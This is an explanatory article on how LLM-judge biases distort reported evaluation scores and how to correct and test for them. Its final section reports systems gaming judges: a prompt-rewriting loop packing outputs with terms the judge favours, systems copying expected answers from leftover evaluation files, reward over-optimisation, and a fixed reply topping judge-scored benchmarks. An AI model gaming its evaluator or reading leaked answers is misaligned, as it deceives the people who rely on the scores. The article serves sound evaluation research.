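# Model-graded scores: how judge bias becomes the reported result, and how to report scores with agreement

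## What a model-graded score measures

An LLM judge, which some engineers call an autograder, is a language model that grades the outputs of an AI system, usually another language model. Researchers and developers use judges to evaluate chatbots, summaries, medical advice and finished office work, chiefly where no program can check an answer against a key. They mostly publish the raw score, which is the share of outputs the judge passed or the average of its ratings. The raw score reflects both the quality of the system and the judge's mistakes, and nobody can separate the two from the number alone.

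### How a judge grades

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the forms of model grading that are still in use. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and rates it, in this paper on a scale of ten. A pass-or-fail verdict is single-answer grading with only two grades. Either form can include a reference solution, which in mathematics reduced the number of trials where GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20.

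The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so pairwise comparison requires many judgments on a long leaderboard. Single ratings scale better but can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

### Why judges replaced people

Older automatic metrics count the words an output shares with a reference text. That works badly for open-ended questions, where two good answers may share few words. People can grade such answers, but Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", and the problem has grown as AI systems produce longer outputs. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of real occupational tasks, each comparison took experts more than an hour on average. RAND, the policy research organisation, also cites cost and speed as the reason to study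 autograders for specialised scientific work.

The MT-Bench study provided the evidence that a model could stand in for human judges. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The researchers concluded that LLM judging "could become a new standard in future benchmarks".

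Besides testing agreement, the same paper reports an "MT-Bench score" for each model, a practice many others have since repeated. The score is GPT-4's average rating over 160 answers: 2.61 for LLaMA-13B, 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4 itself. The paper gives no interval and makes no allowance for the judge's errors, which makes some gains hard to interpret. Fine-tuning a small LLaMA model on about 3,000 conversations raised its score from 2.74 to 5.95, while its result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Some of the gain is surely real, since nobody had trained the base model to hold a conversation. But the paper also notes that a small dataset of this kind can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers.

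High agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including frontier models from spring 2026, and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what two graders would reach by chance, and 1 is perfect.)

### How the raw score became the result

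Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, tracked the use of LLM judges across 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of papers used one before 2023. By 2025, 46% did, and the share with human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Judges may not simply be replacing human evaluation, because papers that used a judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to report human evaluation too, after adjustment for year, task and venue. But only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge (37%) checked its verdicts against people's. Another 179 reported both kinds of evaluation without comparing them, although about three quarters of those had measured at least one criterion both ways. Yang and colleagues used language models to extract these data from the papers. Human annotators agreed with the extraction 95% of the time on whether a paper used a judge, and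 89% on whether it validated one.

Validation against people is less common in a neighbouring field, the study of how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answer is right. Ilia and Aziz (2026) found in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* that 61 of 67 papers used an automated judge, either a language model or a simpler text-matching metric, to decide whether answers were correct. Of those 61 papers, 14 had validated the judge against people.

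Ease of use is part of the explanation. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) argues that LLM judges make evaluation so easy that people skip the work of saying what they want to measure, for whom and why. The organisers of a human study have to do some of that work to write instructions and train graders. An LLM judge returns a percentage whether or not anyone has done it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) observes that people often treat this output as a direct measurement of a model's quality.

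HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health conversations, which a grader model, originally GPT-4.1, scores against written criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a clinical language model, used Gemma-4-31B as the grader instead. For gpt-oss-120b, the one model whose scores the team could compare with OpenAI's, their score was 6.4 points lower on one part of the benchmark. Their scores were higher on the full set and on its hard subset, even though they ran the model at low reasoning effort and OpenAI's figure was for high effort. Less effort should not produce better answers, so the team attributed the difference to the grader. The offset varied with the type of criterion, so no single constant could remove it, and the team decided not to compare their results with published HealthBench scores.

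### A running example

Suppose a judge grades 2,000 outputs of some system and passes 1,200 of them. The raw score is 60%.

To find out what that figure is worth, people grade 200 outputs under a stated procedure for settling disagreements, and the judge grades the same 200. The people's verdicts are the human labels. The 200 outputs with both kinds of verdict make up the calibration set, from which anyone can estimate how often the judge errs:

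| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 90 | 30 |
| Judge: fail | 10 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of outputs people call correct that the judge also passes, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of outputs people call incorrect that the judge also fails, here 70 of 100, or 0.70. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so neither depends on how many correct and incorrect outputs the calibration set contains.

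Youden's J combines them as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 0.60. It is also the difference between two pass rates. The judge passes 90% of the good outputs and 30% of the bad ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often. The example's 0.60 is within the range Fiedler estimated for two real judges on mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Those estimates ran from 0.40 to 0.67, depending on the judge and on the model whose answers it graded. On biology questions they ran from 0.09 to 0.53.

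Plain agreement, which is 160 of 200 or 80% here, doesn't show which way a judge is biased. A second judge with the two rates swapped, a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, would also agree with people on 160 of the 200 outputs and have the same J of 0.60. But on a system that is right half the time, the first judge would give a raw score of 60% and the second 40%.

### The expected raw score

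Those two figures follow from a short calculation. An output can earn a pass in two ways. It can be correct, and the judge recognises it, or it can be incorrect, and the judge misses the fault. Write *accuracy* for the true share of correct outputs, meaning the share that people would pass, and *p* for the raw score to expect on average. Adding the two routes gives

p = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

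Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Fiedler both start from this equation. Collecting the terms that contain accuracy turns it into a straight line:

p = J × accuracy + (1 − specificity)

For the judge in the example, p = 0.60 × accuracy + 0.30, so a raw score of 60% corresponds to a true accuracy of 50%. If 1,000 of the 2,000 outputs are correct, the judge passes 900 of them and 300 of the 1,000 incorrect ones. That makes 1,200 passes, or 60% of all outputs, and a quarter of those passes are mistakes.

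| True accuracy | Expected raw score | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 25% | 45% | +20 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

The judge passes 30% of incorrect outputs and 90% of correct ones, so raw scores range from 30% for a system that is always wrong to 90% for one that is always right. If the judge returned 95% on a large new batch, the assumed error rates would be wrong, since no true accuracy could produce that score.

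The judge overstates the accuracy of systems below 75% and understates the accuracy of systems above it. Its errors cancel when accuracy equals (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the two error rates, here 0.30 / 0.40. At that point the judge wrongly fails 150 of the 1,500 correct outputs and wrongly passes 150 of the 500 incorrect ones. The raw score is then correct even though 300 individual verdicts are wrong, so a raw score that matches the human figure doesn't prove that the judge is accurate. The swapped judge's errors cancel at 25%, and it understates the accuracy of every system above that.

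When J is 0, the score doesn't depend on accuracy. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that passes everything. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so it gives every system 100%.

The corrected score is based on solving the equation for accuracy, given the raw score. The resulting estimate is uncertain because the 0.90 and the 0.70 each come from only 100 outputs.

### Why real gains look smaller

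If the developers improve the system's true accuracy from 50% to 60%, the expected raw score rises from 60% to 66%, so a ten-point gain appears as six. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the expected change in the raw score is the true change multiplied by J, whatever the starting accuracy. With a J of 0.30, the same improvement would appear as a three-point gain.

This shrinkage makes real improvements harder to detect. With 2,000 outputs graded for each version, the difference between two raw scores has a 95% margin of sampling error of about three points. A true gain of five points appears, on average, as a gain of three on the judge's scale, which is about the same size as that margin.

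The condition that the judge's error rates stay stable matters as much as the multiplication. If the new version makes the same number of mistakes but they are harder to detect, the judge's specificity on its outputs may fall from 0.70 to 0.60. The expected raw score then rises from 60% to 65% although the system has not improved. With stable error rates, that rise would require a true gain of more than eight points.

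### Why grading more outputs does not help

Judges are cheap to run, so the natural response to doubt is to grade more. The standard 95% interval around a pass rate of 60% looks like this for different sample sizes:

| Outputs graded | Interval around the raw score | Contains the true 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 74% | yes |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | no |
| 2,000 | 58% to 62% | no |
| 20,000 | 59% to 61% | no |

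The interval measures only how much the raw score might change if the same judge graded another sample. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the judge's pass rate, which is 60%. The ten points of bias come from the error rates, which do not depend on the number of outputs. The smallest sample in the table does best only because its interval happens to be wide enough to include the true pass rate.

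Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates. They drew 1,000 outputs at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, from 0% to 100%, and repeated this 10,000 times. At all but a few levels, the 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy in almost none of the runs. They add that published scores seldom include even this interval. Leaving it out is probably less harmful than ignoring the judge's bias, because a narrow interval around a biased score leads readers to trust the score more than they should.

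### Win rates and ratings

The same equation holds for pairwise comparison if accuracy is replaced by the share of pairs in which people prefer system A. Fiedler points out that a raw win rate then estimates how often the judge prefers A, which may differ from how often people do. Lee and colleagues tested this on data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, so every pair had a human vote. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates of all six models they examined were biased. Three other judges, including Gemini-3-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5, also produced biased win rates.

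Ratings with more than two grades need a larger table of error rates, with one for every combination of human grade and judge grade, and an average can hide these errors. In another simulation by Lee and colleagues, a judge sorted 1,000 imaginary conference papers into six grades, from strong reject (1) to strong accept (6), and tended to avoid the extremes. By the true grades, 250 papers belonged in the top two categories, but the judge put only about 200 there. The average grade was still 3.55 under both sets of grades, because the true average was near the middle of the scale, where the judge's upward and downward errors cancel out. The same judge would lower the average of a stronger batch, much as the pass-or-fail judge lowers scores above 75%.

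### What "true" means

In all these calculations, true accuracy is the share of outputs that people would call correct under a stated standard. Lee and colleagues define it this way and assume either that the people agree or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements. Sensitivity and specificity are also measured against these human judgments, so a judge with a specificity of 0.70 rejected 70% of the outputs that a particular group of people, following particular instructions, marked as incorrect.

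People are fallible graders too. In *GDPval*, two experts from the relevant occupation agreed 71% of the time, while the automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. When voters in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4 and then saw its reasoning, they were willing to change their verdict in 34% of cases. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that human annotations may stop being a reliable ground truth once outputs become very long or complex.

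A judge's measured sensitivity and specificity also depend on who supplies the human labels. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study of text about gang activity in which annotators familiar with that world disagreed strongly with annotators who were not. Either group could have labeled a calibration set, and the same judge, grading the same outputs, would have had a different sensitivity and specificity against each group's labels.

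## Biases found in current judges and how to test for them

Whether a judge's errors favour one system over another depends on which outputs it gets wrong. Sensitivity and specificity measure only how often it errs.

Some errors are random. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so a judge can pass an output on one run and fail it on the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that judges' ratings varied so much between runs that they were "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Random errors affect all systems alike and shrink the measured differences between them. If chance reversed one in ten verdicts in the running example, Youden's J would fall from 0.60 to 0.48, and a true gain of ten points would appear as about five instead of six. Grading each output several times and taking the majority verdict removes much of this noise, as does lowering the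 temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

Systematic bias shifts scores according to a feature of the output, such as its length or formatting. If two systems are equally accurate but only one writes in bullet points, a judge biased towards bullet points will score that one higher, and repeating the grading won't remove the difference. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but were strongly biased towards answers in one position. High consistency doesn't rule out bias, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

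To detect a systematic bias, testers change one feature of an output, keep everything else the same and see whether the verdict changes. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for 12 kinds of bias this way.

### Leniency

A lenient judge passes most outputs, including bad ones. The test is to give it outputs with known faults and count how many it fails, which directly measures its specificity. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, on Google's Chrome for Developers documentation site, recommends using subtle failures as well as obvious ones. One example is a motto for a children's brand, "Experiencing the prehistoric era", which is on theme but too formal for its audience.

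A team at the National University of Singapore found that 14 models were extremely lenient judges (AICET, *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, project page for the 2025 paper *Beyond Consensus*). Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high schools, then judged the feedback from all 14. People annotated the feedback from six of the models. Overall, the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

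A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 has a J of only 0.21. On average, it would give a raw score of 90% to a system that is right 70% of the time, and 94% to one that is right 90% of the time. When faults are rare, plain agreement with people can be high despite this problem. On the better system's outputs, this judge would agree with people 89% of the time, slightly less than the 90% for a judge that passes everything.

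Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but recognised the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Its J of 0.37 is still well above 0.21, so the gain from being stricter outweighed the loss. These results come from one task and from 2025 models, and other judges may do much better or worse.

### Style and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine debiasing strategies on five judges from four companies. It used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, 200 pairs from LLMBar in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, and 375 pairs that Soumik built to isolate single biases.

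In the formatting test, each pair contained the same answer in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and in plain prose. An unbiased judge should declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose, so it runs from −1 to 1. Markdown appeared in both positions to keep order effects out of the score.

Norman and colleagues included the same five judges among their 21, so the two studies' results can be shown side by side. The sections below on length and position explain the last three columns.

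| Judge | Soumik: markdown over prose | Soumik: padded over original | Norman and colleagues: length correlation | Norman and colleagues: position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 | 0.125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 | 0.057 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 | 0.045 |

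The judges would be right to prefer markdown if it is easier to read. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, while the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap between the people and most of the judges is large. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so anyone using a newer judge would need to repeat the test.

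Soumik's pairs test whether formatting decides between equally good answers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a harder version, which pairs a correct answer in plain text with a wrong one that has typeset equations, step headings and labels, to test whether formatting can outweigh correctness.

Both tests use pairs. Someone who publishes a pass rate can run an equivalent test by restyling a few hundred outputs, grading both versions and comparing the two pass rates.

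### Length

Soumik tested for length bias in two ways. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to roughly 40% of its length. The cut answers are a control, because a judge that rejects padding might dislike all long answers.

Llama and the two Gemini models preferred padded answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter originals, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The direction of length bias therefore depends on the judge, and a correction that reduces one judge's bias could increase another's. When comparing a cut answer with the complete version, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

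It is easy to confuse a judge's preference for longer answers with a preference for whichever answer comes first. An earlier version of Soumik's analysis did this because the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 padded pairs. In the corrected scores, the judge favors the longer answer in either position.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers stayed below 0.011. Yet the three judges that preferred padding in Soumik's test were among those 21. The results probably differ because Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench answers, which vary in quality as well as length, and differences in quality can outweigh or offset a preference for padding. A low correlation on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that padding won't affect a judge's verdicts, particularly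 if a developer has started to optimise against its scores.

### Position

Position bias affects pairwise comparison, and testers can check for it by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of verdicts for the first answer departed from one half. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias, 0.192, so it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. A system that always appeared in that position would beat an equally good rival by roughly 69 to 31.

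Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004) showed almost no bias. Newer and larger models were generally less biased than small, cheap ones, but GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) were exceptions.

Soumik's figures are smaller, at most 0.04 for each of the five judges. One of those judges is Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Norman and colleagues measured 0.125. The two studies used different scales and different tests. Soumik put identical answers in both positions, which a judge can easily call a tie. Order has more influence when the answers differ and the choice is close.

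A small net bias can also hide many reversals if the judge favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. Testers should therefore count how often swapping the answers changes the verdict, as well as which position gains. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which swapping changed 25% to 50% of verdicts.

### Preference for its own or related models

A judge may favour its own answers or those of other models from the same developer. A judge that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate bias from differences in quality by comparing only answers of about equal quality.

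One study tested whether models favor their own answers when judging. It collected answers from 20 models to 100 prompts. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, and two answers counted as equal if their average ratings were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The study counted the pairs in which a model chose its own answer both times.

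As a baseline, they had the same model judge equal pairs written by two other models. They named one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. The bias score is the first rate minus the second:

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
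| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Of the 20 models tested as judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. More accurate judges were not consistently less biased. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most accurate at telling clearly good answers from clearly bad ones, but also the most biased towards its own answers.

A bias score near zero can also be misleading. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001, but it almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so its verdicts mostly depended on position. The team therefore also tested whether each model could recognise a clearly better answer, and seven of the 20 models fell short of the 80% threshold.

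Yang, Hu and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences for style and length, but it probably does so only in part. The target in a baseline pair is arbitrary, so the baseline mainly reflects how consistently a judge chooses. If a judge favors markdown and its own answers use more markdown than most, that bias will still appear as self-preference. The definition of equal quality also depends on two language models, although it matched the groupings of three human experts on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

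*Play Favorites* (2025) used expert human ratings instead, on more than 5,000 answers. Of nine judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among those that overrated their own outputs, and they also overrated those of related models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite bias in the later study, so a change in either the method or the model version reversed the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found self-preference in every one. It also found signs of family preference in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models.

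A tester without human labels can still check for bias by having judges from different developers grade the same set of outputs from each developer's models. Suppose a judge from developer A passes 70% of A's outputs and 60% of B's, while a judge from developer B passes 62% of A's and 64% of B's. If the samples are large enough to rule out chance, quality alone cannot explain why the judges rank the two developers' models differently. At least one judge's errors depend on whose output it is grading, but the tester would need human labels to identify which judge.

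### Swapping the order and changing the prompt

In Soumik's version of order swapping, the judge grades each pair twice, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. On MT-Bench, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels from 63.5% to 68.2%, and the other judges gained three points or less. On LLMBar, where every pair has a better answer and a tie is therefore always wrong, agreement fell for all five judges, including GPT-4o, which dropped from 73.4% to 62.3%.

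The loss matters less for a win rate, where a tie can count as half a win for each system. Judging each pair in both orders then cancels the net advantage of either position. Judging each pair once, in random order, does the same on average with half as many judgments, but verdicts that depend on the order still add random error.

Soumik's best configuration combined swapping with a five-criterion rubric and a request to reason step by step. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reached 71.0% agreement on MT-Bench and a Cohen's kappa of 0.549, the highest of any configuration. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 58.0% to 69.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. These figures include ties, and the human voters on MT-Bench often disagreed with one another, so not all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's remaining 29% is judge error. The same configuration reduced Llama's agreement on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%, so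 success on one kind of data doesn't always carry over to another.

Better agreement did not mean less bias, either. Under the combined prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's markdown score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed. Step-by-step reasoning without the rubric or the swap lowered the scores to 0.49 and 0.60, which is still a strong preference. Reasoning does not reliably reduce bias, since Yang, Hu and colleagues found that it sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

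Soumik recommends converting all outputs to the same format before grading, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. A common format is safer because it removes the cue. It is unsuitable only where formatting is part of what the evaluation should measure.

### One criterion per judge

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises guidance on auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. The guidance recommends scoring the same output several times to check stability, and measuring the judge's agreement with human experts, corrected for chance. It also recommends giving each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate evaluator, and running at least two different models on the same output.

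The reason to score each criterion separately is the halo effect, in which polished writing raises the scores for unrelated qualities. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that when one judge rates several criteria together, the scores tend to move together, so a table of five scores may reflect little more than one overall impression. Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, uses a separate grading prompt for each criterion.

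Yang, Hu and colleagues tested a related idea by having judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, then taking the majority of the five choices as the verdict. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models, but by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat and much less in the other three. The same model made all five choices, so the experiment supports splitting the judgment into criteria but does not test separate evaluators. An evaluator that grades only accuracy is still shown the formatting, so it needs the restyling test too.

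### Panels of judges

A panel improves on a single judge if its members make mistakes on different outputs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this holds for nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the correct answer was the one chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators.

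Kohli's measure of independence is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, nine judges provide nine votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/r, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates as the panel's members would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a tester can't identify the best member without human labels, so a panel may still protect against picking a poor judge.

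Judges share errors because their developers use overlapping training text and similar methods, and because a common rubric directs every judge to the same features. In Soumik's formatting test, four judges from three companies strongly preferred markdown, so a majority vote of all five judges would have preferred it too. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

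Agreement between judges on a ranking is even weaker evidence. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three frontier judges grade 32 models on 100 tasks. The judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72. Averaging over many outputs cancels the errors that each judge makes alone but keeps the preferences they share. Google's advice to compare at least two judge models is most useful when the judges disagree, since that shows which outputs a person should check.

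With lenient judges, the voting rule matters more than the size of the panel. Suppose 14 judges each catch a quarter of faulty outputs and err independently. A majority of at least eight would flag a given faulty output about 1% of the time, but at least four would flag it about 48% of the time. In real data, AICET found that a majority vote reduced the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting any feedback that four of the 14 judges flagged reduced it to 2.8%. With stricter judges, the four-flag rule would reject too much good work. Modelling each judge's error rates from five sets of human-labeled feedback reduced the largest error further, to 1.2%, but required about 200 hours of annotation.

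## What happens when a system is optimised against a judge

A judge's error rates are measured on one set of outputs. When developers change a system to raise its score, its outputs change, and the developers keep the changes that raise it. Some of those changes improve the system, but others only make its mistakes harder for the judge to detect.

Suppose the developers in the running example change the style of their system's outputs, adding headings and a confident summary. The judge still passes 90% of the correct outputs, but it now passes 50% of the incorrect ones instead of 30%. The raw score rises from 60% to 70% while accuracy stays at 50%, and Youden's J falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The ten-point rise is well outside the sampling error, so it would pass a significance test. Anyone who corrected the new score with the old error rates would infer that accuracy had risen by almost 17 points.

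This can happen unintentionally when a team picks the best of many prompts or checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), when a program rewrites the prompt automatically, or when developers train the model with the judge's score as its reward.

### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts. Each produces a slightly different style, so the judge's bias varies across prompts, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the biases follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt therefore scores about 5.6 points higher than the average one because of judge bias alone.

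| Prompts compared | Winner's average lead, in standard deviations | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 points |

The prompt with the highest judge score is likely to be one the judge's bias favours, so its score tends to overstate its quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the prompts also differ in quality, and those differences affect the judge's scores as much as the bias does, about half of the winner's lead comes from better quality.

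Sampling error adds to the effect. With 200 outputs per prompt, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If these errors are independent across prompts, the winner of the 20 equal prompts leads by about 8.6 points. Grading the winner again on new questions removes the part due to chance, but the same judge would still put it 3.7 points ahead, and only human labels would show that its true lead is zero.

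Chance can account for a large part of the measured gain even without a judge. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied tasks scored by fixed rules. They ran GEPA, a program that rewrites a prompt many times and returns the version with the best score on a validation set. With 16 validation items, the gain on a question-classification task was 38.8 points on those items but 19.2 on 600 separate items. On a task with bank customers' queries, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points, although GEPA had tried far fewer prompts by then.

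The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of labelled data and report its performance on another, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends. In a related experiment, Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest prompt on 64 items not used in the selection. This removed the average overstatement, but a typical estimate was still off by about 6 points. Confirming a gain of two or three points would therefore take a few hundred items.

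Selection can also happen within a single question, when a system writes several answers and delivers the one the judge rates highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge whose scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but whose choices captured only 21% of the improvement perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. An overall correlation partly reflects which questions tend to get good answers, and that doesn't help a judge choose between two answers to the same question. The judge's grades were also so coarse that about 67% of comparisons were ties.

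### Automatic prompt rewriting

A rewriting program, usually another language model, reads the cases a system failed and proposes a new prompt. If the judge's score rises, the program keeps the new prompt and repeats the process. Many of these proposals make the prompt worse. When Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, the first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the prompt they would replace. In one set of runs with 16 validation items, the score used to choose prompts rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on separate items fell slightly.

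An LLM judge gives the rewriting program something else to exploit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops in production, with nine sets of test cases on contracts and compliance and one on code quality. In one set, a judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain terms. The rewriting program added a standard preamble full of those terms to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding defects.

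That is judge bias. Several of Wahi's other failures also raised scores without improving the system, but the judge did not cause them.

In an early prototype, the loop was supposed to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings initially differed from human ratings by an average of 0.96 points. The rewriting program replaced the whole rubric (the list of grading criteria) with a placeholder. Without criteria, the judge returned prose with no ratings, and the evaluation software silently recorded a 3 for everything. The human average happened to be closer to 3 than to the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell to 0.92 and the loop selected the placeholder prompt. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught this, although the paper's log also lists the incident among its automatic rejections.

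A wrong label caused another failure. Software that converted reviewers' comments into labels recorded some faulty clauses as compliant. It also recorded an agreement as compliant when required tax clauses were missing. The system correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a mistake. The rewriting program then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score and made the system worse.

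In a third case, the systems copied the expected answers from files left over from earlier evaluations. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without the files, the same system scored 68.1%.

These failures need different fixes. A better judge might not have rewarded the preamble of favoured terms, but even a perfect judge would not have helped with the default rating, the wrong label or the leaked answers. Anyone who sees a sudden gain should check the harness and the labels before blaming the judge.

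Wahi's report shows that these failures occur in practice, but not how common they are. It covers one family of models, most of its test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run.

Tuning a judge's own prompt is also a form of optimisation. One version of Wahi's code judge matched the reference rating exactly for 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Overfitting is the likely main cause, but the source of the labels also differed, since people rated the 15 and a model calibrated on those ratings labelled the other 39.

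### Reinforcement learning with the judge as reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Over hundreds of steps, this can find biases that nobody knew the judge had.

The problem arose before LLM judges, with reward models, which are networks trained to predict how much people will like an answer. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against a reward model and used a separate model to stand in for true quality. As optimisation continued, the reward model's scores kept rising while the stand-in's scores peaked and then fell, a pattern now known as over-optimisation. In 2024 *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* showed that giving the same fixed reply to every question could earn top scores on several benchmarks with LLM judges, including MT-Bench.

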